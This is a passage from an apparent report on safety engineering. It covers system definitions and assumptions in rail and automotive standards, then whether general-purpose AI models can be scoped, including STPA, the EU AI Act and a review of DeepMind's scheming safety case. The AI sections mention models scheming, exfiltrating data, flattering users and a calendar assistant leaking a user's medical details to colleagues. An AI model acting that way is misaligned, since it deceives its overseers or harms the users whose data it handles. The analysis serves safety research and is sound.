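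Limits on the operating environment are also assumptions. Koopman and Widen point out that standards have often relied on a human operator to enforce these limits, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. A self-driving car has to detect for itself when it has left the conditions it was designed for. If the definition excludes heavy rain, engineers don't have to show that the car can complete a trip in it, but they should still analyse what the car does if heavy rain starts mid-trip despite a sunny forecast.

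### What European rail law can repair

Four rules in Regulation 402/2013 deal with omissions from a system definition. A railway that wanted to introduce the driverless trains would have to apply them if it judged the change significant.

Under the Commission's first rule, the railway organisations concerned must work together to identify and manage the hazards at each relevant interface. The proposer, who is responsible for the change, must first write down each organisation's tasks, then coordinate the work and find a solution if the others cannot agree. The suppliers of the perception and processing modules would therefore have to discuss what happens when one module passes an uncertain detection to the other. They would have a good chance of discovering that 60% is not enough to make the train brake.

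Joint management works only for interfaces that somebody has identified, and only between organisations involved in the process, directly or through a contract. The proposer can use contracts to include suppliers and their subcontractors, but it usually has no such contract with a landowner whose trees might fall on the line.

An organisation can transfer a hazard when it needs a safety measure that it cannot carry out itself. In the earlier example of drivers who use cameras when closing the doors, the train operator depends on platform lights that another company maintains. The operator can transfer the hazard of a dark platform to that company, but only if the company agrees. The hazard does not count as controlled until the company has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on a solution.

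This rule addresses cases where two teams each believe the other is dealing with a problem. The regulation also prohibits the proposer from giving an organisation safety requirements beyond its responsibility and control. Anyone who later discovers that a safety measure is inadequate must tell the proposer, who informs the organisation responsible for it. That organisation must then warn others affected, including any it knows to be using the same measure in other systems.

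A transfer cannot deal with a hazard that nobody has identified, and an agreement to maintain the lights does not guarantee that somebody will replace a broken one promptly. The transfer may also come too late for the best solution. *Clarification Note on Safe Integration* (Jovicic, 2020), non-binding guidance from the European Union Agency for Railways, describes public authorities that buy trains without consulting the companies that will run them. If the buyer involves the future operator from the start, engineers can remove some risks by changing the design. Otherwise, the operator may have to accept restrictive rules for using and maintaining the finished trains.

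The broadest rule requires the proposer to ensure that risk management covers both the system and its integration into the railway as a whole, whatever the system definition includes. A proposer therefore cannot avoid responsibility for the hazard between perception and processing by defining them as separate systems. ISO 26262 also covers interactions between safety-related electronic systems, but only if malfunctioning behaviour causes the hazard.

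Jovicic explains that integration includes a change's effects on unchanged equipment, people and maintenance, although people in the industry often think it means only checking that the parts are technically compatible. The proposer must also consider temporary risks. If a railway introduces driverless trains gradually, for example, track workers may have to deal with both old and new trains for years, and the risks may differ from those of either system alone. Jovicic maintains that integration must be safe even if the change is not significant under the regulation.

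To meet this duty, a railway needs a top-down analysis of the whole system. Jovicic warns that good analyses of the parts cannot always make up for not having a whole-system analysis. The infrastructure manager and train operators share responsibility for changes to the whole railway. The infrastructure manager normally leads when the change is to the network, and the train operator when it affects vehicles or their operation.

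This is a strong rule for assigning responsibility, but the proposer must still describe the railway well enough for analysts to find the hazards. Jovicic calls an exhaustive system definition critical to the work. The duty also ends at the edge of the railway. Closing a level crossing removes the danger of trains hitting cars there, but ambulances may then need ten more minutes to reach a village. An analysis that covered the whole railway might still leave out the harm to patients.

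Finally, the regulation makes risk assessment iterative. A competent team with wide-ranging expertise must look for all reasonably foreseeable hazards in the system, its functions where appropriate, and its interfaces. The assessment is complete only when the proposer has shown that all safety requirements are met and that no further reasonably foreseeable hazards need to be considered. If engineers discover a new hazard while checking the requirements, the proposer must record it and assess its risk.

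This prevents a team from dismissing a late discovery because it was not in the original definition, but it gives no way to know when the list is complete. What a team can reasonably foresee depends on who is in it, so a team without a track worker might not think of yellow jackets. The independent assessor may notice the gap but could also share the team's blind spots.

The regulation also allows a shorter search for hazards, which can preserve old assumptions. If an accepted code of practice controls a risk, the team need only check that the code is relevant and identify any departures from it. Foreste and colleagues found that codes of practice usually assume a train has a driver. Where they could not tell whether a code fully controlled a hazard on a driverless train, they estimated the risk in more detail. A team that skipped this check could apply the passenger alarm rule correctly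 and still leave a burning train in a tunnel.

The railway must keep maintaining the hazard record once the system is in service. It can then add hazards that nobody foresaw, although it may learn of some only from an accident.

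## Components defined before their final use is known

A chip maker may sell the same microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, to companies that make brakes, windscreen wipers and battery chargers. The engineers who design the chip have no item definition to work from, because most of those products don't exist yet. They have to assume what the customers will need and write the assumptions down.

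ISO 26262 calls such a part a *safety element out of context*, a safety-related element that its supplier does not develop for a specific item. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that it can't be an item, because an item carries out a function of the whole vehicle and the supplier has no particular vehicle in mind. The nearest railway equivalent is the *generic product* in EN 50129, the standard for electronic signalling systems.

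Both ideas come from IEC 61508, under which a supplier writes a *safety manual* stating what a part does, how it can fail and what its users must do. The car industry needed more detail because developing a car's brake may involve a chip maker, a brake supplier and a car manufacturer. ISO (2012) notes that IEC 61508 has no specific requirements for managing development across several organisations.

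### Developing a part against assumptions

The supplier follows most of the usual process but starts from assumptions about the safety requirements a customer would give the part, including their ASILs, and about the design around the part, such as the power supply. Its engineers derive hardware or software requirements from these assumptions, then build and test the part.

The supplier can therefore make only a conditional claim. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) quotes the standard as allowing customers to use the element in different items "when the validity of its assumptions can be established during integration". Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) separates assumptions about use, such as timing and the safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, from assumptions about the environment, such as communication protocols and electrical characteristics. The supplier's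 safety manual also gives instructions for integrating, configuring and testing the element.

The *integrator*, the company that builds the part into its own product, must check the assumptions. Microchip, a chip maker, requires integrators to fulfil every assumption of use listed in its safety manual. Texas Instruments claims only that one of its components "aids in achieving" systematic integrity, or freedom from design errors, up to ASIL B. This caution is sensible because a brake with a well-designed chip can still release on a hill if the integrator connects the chip wrongly.

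Many parts also have settings, and a fault may appear only in certain combinations. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) explains that the supplier should verify every configuration or justify verifying fewer. A chip with 20 on/off settings has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, configurations, and testing each for one minute would take about two years.

### A microcontroller in the parking brake

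Suppose the engineers choose a microcontroller for the control unit of the invented parking brake. The chip is also invented, and its safety manual contains three assumptions.

| Assumption | Supplier's reason | Does it hold in the parking brake? |
|---|---|---|
| M1: the temperature around the chip stays between −40 and +105 °C | The failure rates in the manual apply only in this range | Yes. The outside temperature is at most 85 °C, and heat from the control unit adds up to 15 °C |
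| M2: a separate circuit cuts power to the motors if the chip stops sending a regular signal | A chip that has crashed can't reliably switch anything off | Yes, once the engineers add the circuit. Clamped wheels stay clamped without power |
| M3: the chip never runs for more than 24 hours without restarting | The chip tests its memory-checking circuit only when it starts | No |

M2 needs more thought than the table shows, because the brake grips weakly if the circuit cuts the power while the motors are halfway through clamping. The HARA team has already considered a weak grip under the guide word "stuck", but a crashed chip can't report the fault, so the engineers have to make the dashboard warn the driver whenever messages from the brake stop.

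M3 would hold in most cars, because the control unit switches off after each trip. But this car's manufacturer has added the feature that lets owners move the car by phone, so the control unit stays on to receive the phone's signal. If an owner leaves the car at an airport for three weeks, the chip runs for 504 hours.

The long interval allows faults to stay hidden. The memory-checking circuit corrects errors in the chip's memory, so if the circuit breaks, nobody notices until a memory error occurs, perhaps one that releases the brake. Suppose the circuit breaks at a constant rate λ and the chip tests it every T hours. A fault then stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the probability that the circuit is broken at any given moment is about λT/2. With an invented rate of one failure in 10 million hours:

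- T = 24 hours: 10⁻⁷ × 24 ÷ 2 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶
- T = 504 hours: 10⁻⁷ × 504 ÷ 2 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

The protection is now 21 times as likely to be missing when the chip needs it, but the probability is still only about one in 40,000.

The engineers have to carry out an *impact analysis* to work out what the mismatch affects and what to do about it. Embitel, an automotive software company, lists three options: accept the difference, change the item or its safety concept, or change the element.

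The engineers could accept the difference if the brake still met its safety targets with the higher figure. To show this, they would need λ, but the manual might give only a total failure rate calculated for daily restarts.

The engineers could change the item so that the control unit restarts every night while the car is parked. The phone feature would stop working for a few seconds, and they would have to show that the motors can't move during the restart. They could also ask the supplier for a chip that tests the circuit while running, but they might wait months for the new version and its safety evidence.

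Šljivo and colleagues also mention replacing the component or adding a "wrapper" that converts its signals into a compatible format. A wrapper wouldn't help here. The nightly restart is probably the best choice, because it makes the supplier's assumption true again and the existing evidence still applies.

### Writing assumptions as contracts

Some broken assumptions matter more than others, and a plain list doesn't show which. Šljivo and colleagues therefore write assumptions as *contracts*, each of which pairs an assumption with what the component guarantees if the assumption holds. A strong contract ⟨A, G⟩ has an assumption A that must be true wherever anyone uses the component. A weak contract ⟨B, H⟩ adds a guarantee H that applies only in some settings:

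- if A holds, the component guarantees G
- if A and B both hold, it also guarantees H

M1 would be a strong assumption, because the supplier doesn't want anyone to use the chip above 105 °C. M3 could be a weak one, because a chip that runs for three weeks may still calculate correctly, although the customer loses the guarantee about hidden faults. An integrator who can see this knows which part of the safety argument needs fixing.

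Šljivo and colleagues apply the method to software that automatically positions the lifting arm on two construction machines. They attach the test results that support each guarantee to its contract. A customer that doesn't need a guarantee can leave the related evidence out of its own safety case. They developed the method because ISO 26262 specifies what information an integrator needs but gives little guidance on how to reuse it systematically.

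### Generic products and specific stations

In rail, NEN (2018), the Dutch edition of EN 50129, separates three types of development. Take an interlocking, which prevents conflicting routes, and the electronic units that switch the signal lamps:

- The lamp unit is a *generic product*. Its supplier analyses it without any particular application in mind.
- An interlocking designed for a class of similar stations is a *generic application*. Its safety case also covers the procedure for adapting it to each station.
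- The interlocking installed at one station is a *specific application*, including its track data and wiring.

Each type has its own safety case, which can refer to the earlier ones without repeating their assessments. For the specific station, the engineers must show that the track data match the real tracks and that the installed system matches the design. The Irish rail regulator, CRR, states in its safety case template that only a safety case for the specific project can support authorisation. A generic safety case can support the project's safety case but not replace it.

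The supplier of a generic product has to make assumptions about its context, interfaces and hazards. Under EN 50129, these assumptions become application conditions unless the supplier shows that the users' processes already deal with them. No condition is needed where general laws or standards already prevent the hazard. Anyone who receives a condition from another safety case must close it with evidence or pass it on to the next user. Three invented conditions for the lamp unit might be handled as follows.

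| Condition | In the generic interlocking | At the specific station |
|---|---|---|
| L1: if a red lamp fails, the interlocking must hold the previous signal at red | The designers program this response and close the condition with test results | Nothing remains to be done |
| L2: the cable to the signal must be no longer than 2 km | The designers pass it on as a rule for anyone who plans a station | The planners close it by recording that the longest cable is 1.4 km |
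| L3: staff must test the unit's backup circuit every 12 months | The designers pass it on unchanged | The project passes it to the maintenance company, which must follow it for as long as the unit is in use |

L3 shows why the handover continues after the railway accepts the system. The supplier's claim depends on someone who may start work 20 years after the supplier's engineers wrote the condition. EN 50129 therefore requires every condition to have an identified recipient and to be understandable without other documents.

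The standard also requires engineers to link each condition to at least one hazard. If they can't find a hazard for a rule, either the rule isn't an application condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. For example, engineers who ask which hazard L2 prevents might discover that a long cable can pick up enough stray current to light a lamp that should be dark.

More generic systems usually need more conditions, because their suppliers know less about how customers will use them. NEN warns that integrating a part with many conditions can take a lot of work. It lists common problems: conditions that only describe the system, conditions that a better design would have made unnecessary, conditions that nobody could reasonably apply, and ambiguous or badly translated wording. The most dangerous problem is a condition that people wrongly believe they have applied.

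CENELEC published a new edition, *EN 50129* (2026), in May 2026, and national standards bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. The new edition still has clauses on application conditions and on generic and specific safety cases. Its main changes concern other subjects, including cybersecurity and tests before a system enters service.

### Parts that nobody built for safety

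Signalling engineers also use ordinary computer monitors, network switches and operating systems. Developing special versions for railways could be too expensive, or even impossible for the most advanced technology. The manufacturers of the ordinary products have usually made no safety claims and listed no assumptions.

EN 50129 lets engineers use this equipment for part of a safety function if they know at least its functions, interfaces, hardware or software constraints, failure rate and conditions of use. They include the equipment in the system definition and treat it as a black box in their tests and analyses. For each dangerous way it could fail, they must show that the failure isn't credible, provide a full safety demonstration, or detect the failure from outside the equipment and bring the system to a safe state in time.

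For example, a monitor that shows a signaller which tracks are occupied might freeze. The engineers can't examine its software, but they could add a device that watches a small flashing square in the corner of the screen and switches the monitor off if the square stops flashing. The device works without the engineers knowing why the monitor froze. They must also have a plan for changes to the product, and the standard gives disabling automatic software updates as an example. Otherwise, the manufacturer could change the monitor's behaviour without knowing that a railway relies on it.

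For cars, ISO (2023) describes a similar approach in a draft on existing software not developed to ISO 26262. Integrators classify the software by its complexity and by how uncertain they are about its development, since both make hidden mistakes more likely. They check that unused functions can't interfere with safety and that any unintended behaviour is sufficiently low in risk. A company may also set a complexity limit, above which the draft does not recommend using the software.

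*Certify the Uncertified* considers whether Jailhouse, a program that divides one computer among several operating systems, could become a safety element out of context, although it wasn't written as a vehicle component. The paper treats proof that the divisions can't interfere with each other as only a starting point, and certification as a long way off.

### When the item or its surroundings change

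An integrator's checks apply to one version of a part in one version of an item, used in one environment. Changing any of these can make an assumption false, even if the part stays the same.

For the delivery van with the ASIL B parking brake, the manufacturer could have chosen a chip that its supplier claims is suitable up to ASIL B. If the manufacturer later sells the van in hilly towns, the requirement rises to ASIL D. The chip is as reliable as before, but the supplier's claim no longer meets the requirement. After the impact analysis, the manufacturer might choose a different chip or add a second, independent means of preventing the brake's release.

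Under EN 50129, engineers must assess every change request for its effect on safety, even if the request was made for other reasons. If a change could affect the system, connected systems or the environment, they repeat the relevant part of the safety work and update the safety case. CENELEC notes in the 2026 edition that when a system is partly modified, the new part may comply with the current version of the standard and the rest with the previous one, so nobody can declare that the whole system complies with a single version.

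Suppliers can reduce this work by dividing a product into smaller elements. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes network software that HCC Embedded sells as separate safety elements, each with its own development evidence. Customers can choose only the modules they need, but they still have to adapt them to their own item and write new tests based on its requirements and assumptions.

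### Mutual recognition in European rail law

Article 15(5) of the European Commission's Regulation 402/2013 sets legal conditions for reusing a safety assessment. Once a system or part of one has been accepted under the regulation's process, no other assessment body may call the safety assessment report into question when it assesses the same system again. For this rule to apply, a railway must show that it will use the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, and the original assessment must have used equivalent criteria for accepting risk.

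Suppose a railway in Portugal has accepted the lamp unit and a railway in Finland wants to use it. If the Finnish railway uses the unit to control road lights at a level crossing instead of railway signals, the functional conditions have changed. If it tests the backup circuit every two years instead of every year, the operational conditions have changed. If the unit has to work at −35 °C and the Portuguese assessment only considered temperatures down to −10 °C, the environmental conditions have also changed.

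The requirement for the same conditions is strict, but once a supplier meets it, a later assessor who dislikes the first assessor's methods can't start again. Without this requirement, a supplier could use a favourable report on an easy railway to avoid scrutiny on a difficult one.

No two railways are identical, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. When conditions are only similar, the regulation offers a more flexible alternative: a railway can use the accepted system as a *reference system*, a comparable system that has proved acceptably safe in use. It must then identify the deviations and show that its own system is at least as safe. The Finnish railway could accept the Portuguese evidence on the unit's software and investigate the effects of cold separately.

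EN 50129 has a related rule for *cross-acceptance*, in which one authority accepts, without further assessment, a product that another has approved. This is possible for generic products and generic applications but never for specific applications. For example, one station's track data are of no use at another, even if both have the same interlocking.

### Assumptions that suppliers omit or integrators can't check

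A supplier's claim is valid in a new context only if the supplier has listed the assumptions that matter and the integrator can check them. The first Ariane 5 launch, in June 1996, is a well-known case in which these conditions were not met. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its navigation unit came from Ariane 4, and the software stored one value related to horizontal speed as a number that could not exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never had enough horizontal speed to reach this limit, but Ariane 5 did, and the main and backup units both shut down. The engineers had not tested the unit with Ariane 5's flight path.

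Published accounts of the car industry mainly describe confusion, not accidents. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) analysed difficulties with the method in a supply chain from car maker to chip maker. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, written before the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, reports that component makers often didn't know exactly how customers would use their parts or which other components the parts would have to work with. These accounts show that the handover is difficult, but not how often it leads to an unsafe vehicle.

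Integrators have trouble too. In IQPC's *Conference Day 1*, an industry event programme, Martin Oberkönig compares building a system from such elements to solving a jigsaw puzzle. Suppliers sometimes keep an element's scope vague so that they can sell it for more purposes. The integrator then has to work out what the element covers, whether another element already satisfies an assumption, and how to justify ignoring an optional assumption. For example, the safety manual for each of two elements might include the assumption that the other element detects a power failure. The integrator would discover this only by comparing the manuals.

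Such comparisons can also reveal an assumption that one supplier forgot, provided another supplier recorded it. In an example from Šljivo and colleagues, one component's timing depends on the settings of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, but the contract for a related component makes no assumption about those settings. The mismatch prompts the engineers to ask whether the second component's timing depends on them too.

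*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends that companies explain how they derived their assumptions and argue explicitly that their list of assumptions is complete. A standard may require techniques for finding assumptions, but it doesn't spell out the argument that these techniques find all of them. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge it. For instance, if a supplier argued that its list covers every condition its customers have reported in ten years, a reviewer could point out that no customer had ever left the chip running for three weeks.

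A supplier's list of assumptions is more likely to have omissions when a part moves to another industry. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) examines whether aircraft equipment makers can use safety evidence for car chips. Some of it should be useful, because both industries need to know how a chip fails. But an aircraft at cruising altitude receives far more cosmic radiation than a car, which can change values in a chip's memory. A supplier that considered only cars might have no reason to list altitude as an assumption.

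ISO 21448 also allows suppliers to address performance limits in an element developed out of context. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies this approach to software that plans an automated vehicle's path. The supplier documents its assumptions about use and the situations known to cause poor performance, and the car maker checks the assumptions at the level of the whole vehicle. Performance limits are harder to list than hardware faults, because a chip maker can work through known ways in which circuits fail, while the supplier of a path planner has to anticipate traffic situations. The supplier of a general-purpose AI model would have to write conditions of use for a much wider range of products.

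Even a complete list is only as useful as the integrator's own item definition. The parking brake engineers found the problem with M3 because they knew the control unit stayed on for the phone feature. If another team had added that feature without updating the item definition, the engineers would have compared M3 with a control unit that switches off after every trip and marked the assumption as fulfilled.

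## Can a general-purpose model be defined in this way?

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. One model might answer complaints for a bank, write software for a games studio and help a teenager with chemistry homework. Its developer has a harder job defining it than the supplier of a path planner, who at least knows what task the software will perform.

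A sceptic could argue that the methods of ISO 26262 and EN 50126 therefore fail for such a model:

1. This kind of hazard analysis needs a list of functions and operating situations before it starts.
2. Nobody can write that list for a general-purpose model.
3. So the analysis cannot be complete for the model.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains many of the best arguments for doubting that a general-purpose model can be defined in this way. It says that traditional safety cases rely on "well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures, and known failure modes", and that modern AI systems are the opposite. The engineers in the invented parking brake example chose the brake's three functions before building it, whereas a model's developers train it on huge amounts of data towards a simple objective, such as predicting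 the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. The model's behaviour also varies with the wording of a request and the tools it can use. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not control the updates, so its customers may be using a different version from the one it analysed.

After reviewing 112 studies, Lee and colleagues still see a use for safety cases in AI. They propose templates for conditional claims, which include the assumed context, controls and capabilities. Such a claim already contains part of a scoping definition.

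Feakins and colleagues are more confident about the older methods. They think that relevant techniques from industries such as nuclear power and aviation carry over to AI, including hazard logs and the assessment of remaining risk, and that the work should still begin with the scope of the system and its context. Researchers who recommend safety cases for AI usually cite the record of safety cases in those industries, and Feakins and colleagues argue that this record would be no reason to use them for AI if none of the techniques carried over. However, they expect many quantitative and formal methods to be hard to apply because the models are so complex and unpredictable.

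### Starting from losses

The first premise is true of the HARA in ISO 26262, as the parking brake's forgotten function showed. But STPA, which engineers have also applied to automated vehicles, starts from *losses* (outcomes that the people concerned will not accept) and works backwards to their causes.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tries this on a scenario in which an AI company uses a model of unknown trustworthiness to write code and run experiments for its own secret research. Mylius lists six losses and follows up one, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. The next step is to find hazards, which in STPA are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that the model transmits sensitive data to outsiders, and the corresponding constraint is that it must not do so. This constraint applies whether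 the model is writing code, tidying files or summarising papers, so nobody has to list its tasks first.

The analyst then maps which people and programs give commands to which others, and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it wrongly, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong length of time. For example, the command to shut the model down might come too late because managers want an urgent project finished first. Testing the model would never reveal that cause.

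These questions resemble the guide words of a HAZOP, but they apply to the commands in the surrounding system. The list of commands is manageable because people designed that system, whereas nobody designed the model's abilities one by one. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), an earlier adaptation of STPA, also accounts for uncertainty about what an AI system can do. It finds that the method can detect sources of harm in both development and operation.

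The first premise is therefore false as a general claim about hazard analysis. This is of limited help to the sceptic's opponents, because Mylius's first stage is still called "Scope and system definition". That stage describes a single deployment, meaning a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, users and controls in one use. In this deployment, the model can read and write files in a code repository and use a web browser. The system boundary includes the whole company but not the internet, and the analysis excludes everything that happened before deployment.

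The list of losses also sets the scope of the analysis. All six losses that Mylius lists fall on the AI company: loss of intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and ability to operate. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as damage to national security. Without them, if criminals used leaked code to attack a hospital, the analysis would include the company's loss of intellectual property but not the harm to patients.

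The evidence for STPA in this field is still limited. Mylius worked from a published sketch rather than a real company's system, and traced only four unsafe commands to their causes. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That suggests a small team can apply the method, but the pilot concerned the reliability of online services, which have specified functions.

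### Starting from dangerous capabilities

Companies that develop the most capable models mostly start with a few categories of risk rather than a definition of the system. For each category, their safety frameworks set a level of capability that would trigger protective measures. For example, if tests showed that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, its developer might restrict access and guard the model more closely against theft. The developer doesn't need to know which products will contain the model, because the danger comes from what it could do in any of them.

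Listing categories of risk is a workable way to scope an analysis of something that has no fixed purpose, but the list can leave risks out. Google DeepMind's framework has three categories: misuse by people, AI that carries out AI research, and *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that these don't cover every risk, such as a criminal misusing a model that is also misaligned. In other work, DeepMind discusses harm from mistakes and from many AI systems interacting, but the framework includes neither. If an AI assistant misread a request and deleted a clinic's appointments, the accident would fit none of the three categories, because nobody would have misused the assistant and it would not have been pursuing aims its developers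 didn't intend.

It is not very clear how companies arrive at their categories. According to Mylius, the frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius accepts that it makes sense to work on the worst known dangers first, but without a systematic search, nobody can say much about what is missing from the list.

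Some proposals for AI safety cases also set a minimum size of harm. An influential one by Joshua Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a slightly wrong goal that a model learned in training would then be a hazard only once the damage reached billions of dollars. They note that such a threshold can also exclude the psychological harm from a model that flatters its users.

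In a HARA, a minor event gets a low rating but stays in the table, where a reviewer can dispute the rating. If the analysis covers only harms above a minimum size, somebody has to judge a hazard's severity before it enters the table, and a reviewer won't see a hazard that was wrongly left out. A developer can reasonably spend most of its effort on catastrophes, but it could still record the smaller hazards it has set aside, as European rail law requires.

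### Narrowing the deployment

The second premise is hard to deny for a model by itself. Even a developer with years of usage records from its older models could not list everything people will ask of the next one. But people use the model inside a deployment, and someone can limit that deployment to a much narrower set of uses.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an assistant that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as an existing work meeting. The assistant correctly moves the meeting, but it also tells the user's colleagues that the treatment is the reason.

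To anticipate such problems, Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA. They list the people affected, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy and could lose it, while the other people at the meeting value prompt notice and could miss a change. Emails must therefore leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and everyone invited must hear promptly about a change. Doshi and colleagues then write both requirements as rules that a program can check. The first blocks any email containing information that is private from its recipient. The second makes the assistant email everyone invited as soon as it changes an event.

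They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system so that a program can search its possible sequences of steps, up to a set length. Without the rules, the search quickly found private data leaking into an email. With them, it found no violations, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings. The test used a mathematical model of the assistant, not a working product, and the rules rely on private data being labelled correctly. If a tool labelled the clinic appointment "public", the rule would let the email through.

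A rough count shows why a short list of tools helps. An assistant that makes five tool calls in a row can combine its tools in the following number of ways:

- with 3 tools: 3⁵ = 243
- with 50 tools: 50⁵ = 312,500,000

The model could be the same in both cases. Analysts could read 243 sequences in a day or two, but would need software and broad rules for the larger number. The count also leaves out what the assistant writes. An assistant that can send emails can insult a client or promise a refund, and a list of its tools will not rule that out.

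The reliability of a limit on a deployment also depends on what enforces it. An assistant without a payment tool can't make a payment itself, but one that is only instructed not to discuss medical matters might still do so. An analysis that left out every medical conversation would therefore depend on the model always following that instruction. The roadworks vehicle's speed limit raised the same problem. Doshi and colleagues want something independent of the assistant to check every tool call before it runs. This looks feasible for the calendar rules, but a check for bad medical advice is much harder to write.

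Limiting who the users are can also narrow a deployment, since twenty trained clerks will ask for a smaller range of things than the public will. But some companies want a broad product. A public chatbot is supposed to answer questions about nearly anything, and a coding assistant with web access can reach a large part of the world's computers. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow assistant because the wide scope of general-purpose ones makes it difficult to write precise safety requirements. The second premise is therefore still mostly right about the chatbot, although it is wrong about the calendar assistant.

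### Purpose and capability in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act similarly separates models from the systems that contain them. For systems, it relies on "intended purpose", an idea from product safety law. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains that this idea fits awkwardly with products such as ChatGPT that have no specific purpose. The table below paraphrases the main definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page and applies them to the calendar assistant.

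| Term | Meaning in the Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The use that the provider intends for a system, including its context and conditions, according to the instructions, sales materials and technical documents | Resolving clashes in an office worker's calendar |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems | An employee uses the assistant to find out why a colleague is often away |
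| General-purpose AI model | A model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and that companies can build into many different systems | The language model that plans the assistant's steps |
| General-purpose AI system | A system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes | A chatbot that uses the same model |
| Systemic risk | A risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale through the products built on them | The model helps attackers break into computers, whichever product they use |

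The definition of a model doesn't mention an intended purpose and applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, says that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A company that builds a model into its own system, called a "downstream provider", supplies the missing purpose, much as the brake maker does for a chip developed out of context.

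The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are strict about general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*).

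Suppose a company advertises an assistant "for every task in your business". Screening job applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, so the company would have a high-risk system even if it had never considered recruitment. It could exclude recruitment, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that the exclusion must be clear and coherent across all relevant documents and that this may be hard to achieve. One advertisement showing a manager ranking CVs might undo the exclusion. If the exclusion held and a customer still used the assistant for recruitment, the customer would generally bear the regulatory burden, because it chose and directed that use.

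Under these guidelines, a provider that says nothing about the uses of its general-purpose system would have to meet the requirements for every high-risk use. This gives providers a good incentive to write a proper definition, but it doesn't guarantee that the definition is true. An assistant can rank CVs just as well when its documents exclude recruitment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also gives the provider's description more weight. An AI system now fulfils a "safety function" if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if the provider intends it only for convenience or automation. As with the car that brakes for "any pedestrian the camera recognises", the company's wording helps to decide what comes under scrutiny. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August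 2025, but the effects of the amendment will take time to appear because most of the high-risk rules start only in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2028.

### A safety case without a system definition

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Barrett and colleagues later reviewed the case from outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but could not work out exactly what the argument was about.

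| Question | What the reviewers could not determine |
|---|---|
| What is the system? | Whether "AI model" means only the language model, or also its memory, tools, safeguards and the software that runs it as an agent |
| Where does it operate? | Whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
| Who uses it? | Which teams, for which tasks, with how much autonomy and under whose supervision |
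| Which harm counts? | Where "severe harm" begins |
| Which causes count? | Whether the case covers mistakes, or people misusing a model that is also scheming |
| What is the case for? | Whether DeepMind used it to decide on deployment or published it only as research |

The reviewers had to fill some of these gaps themselves. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers considered this unworkable for a review, so they chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also described the system themselves as having 11 components, including the people who assign tasks and those who can stop the model. By their account, DeepMind's tests had covered only one of these components, the language model.

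Without a defined environment, the reviewers had trouble rating exposure. They were trying to judge how rigorous the case needed to be by using severity, exposure and controllability, the three ratings used to determine an ASIL. Severity was high by DeepMind's own description. Exposure depended on what "internal deployment" meant, and could be high if staff across Google used the model in their work on Search, Android or Chrome, which reach billions of people. The groups rating the driverless pod had the same trouble for the same reason.

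This was one review of one safety case, and the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. They received some clarification of the main claim before they started and gave the company a chance to comment on a draft. DeepMind may well have an unpublished description of the system. The reviewers also held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research. They regard the gaps as typical of the field.

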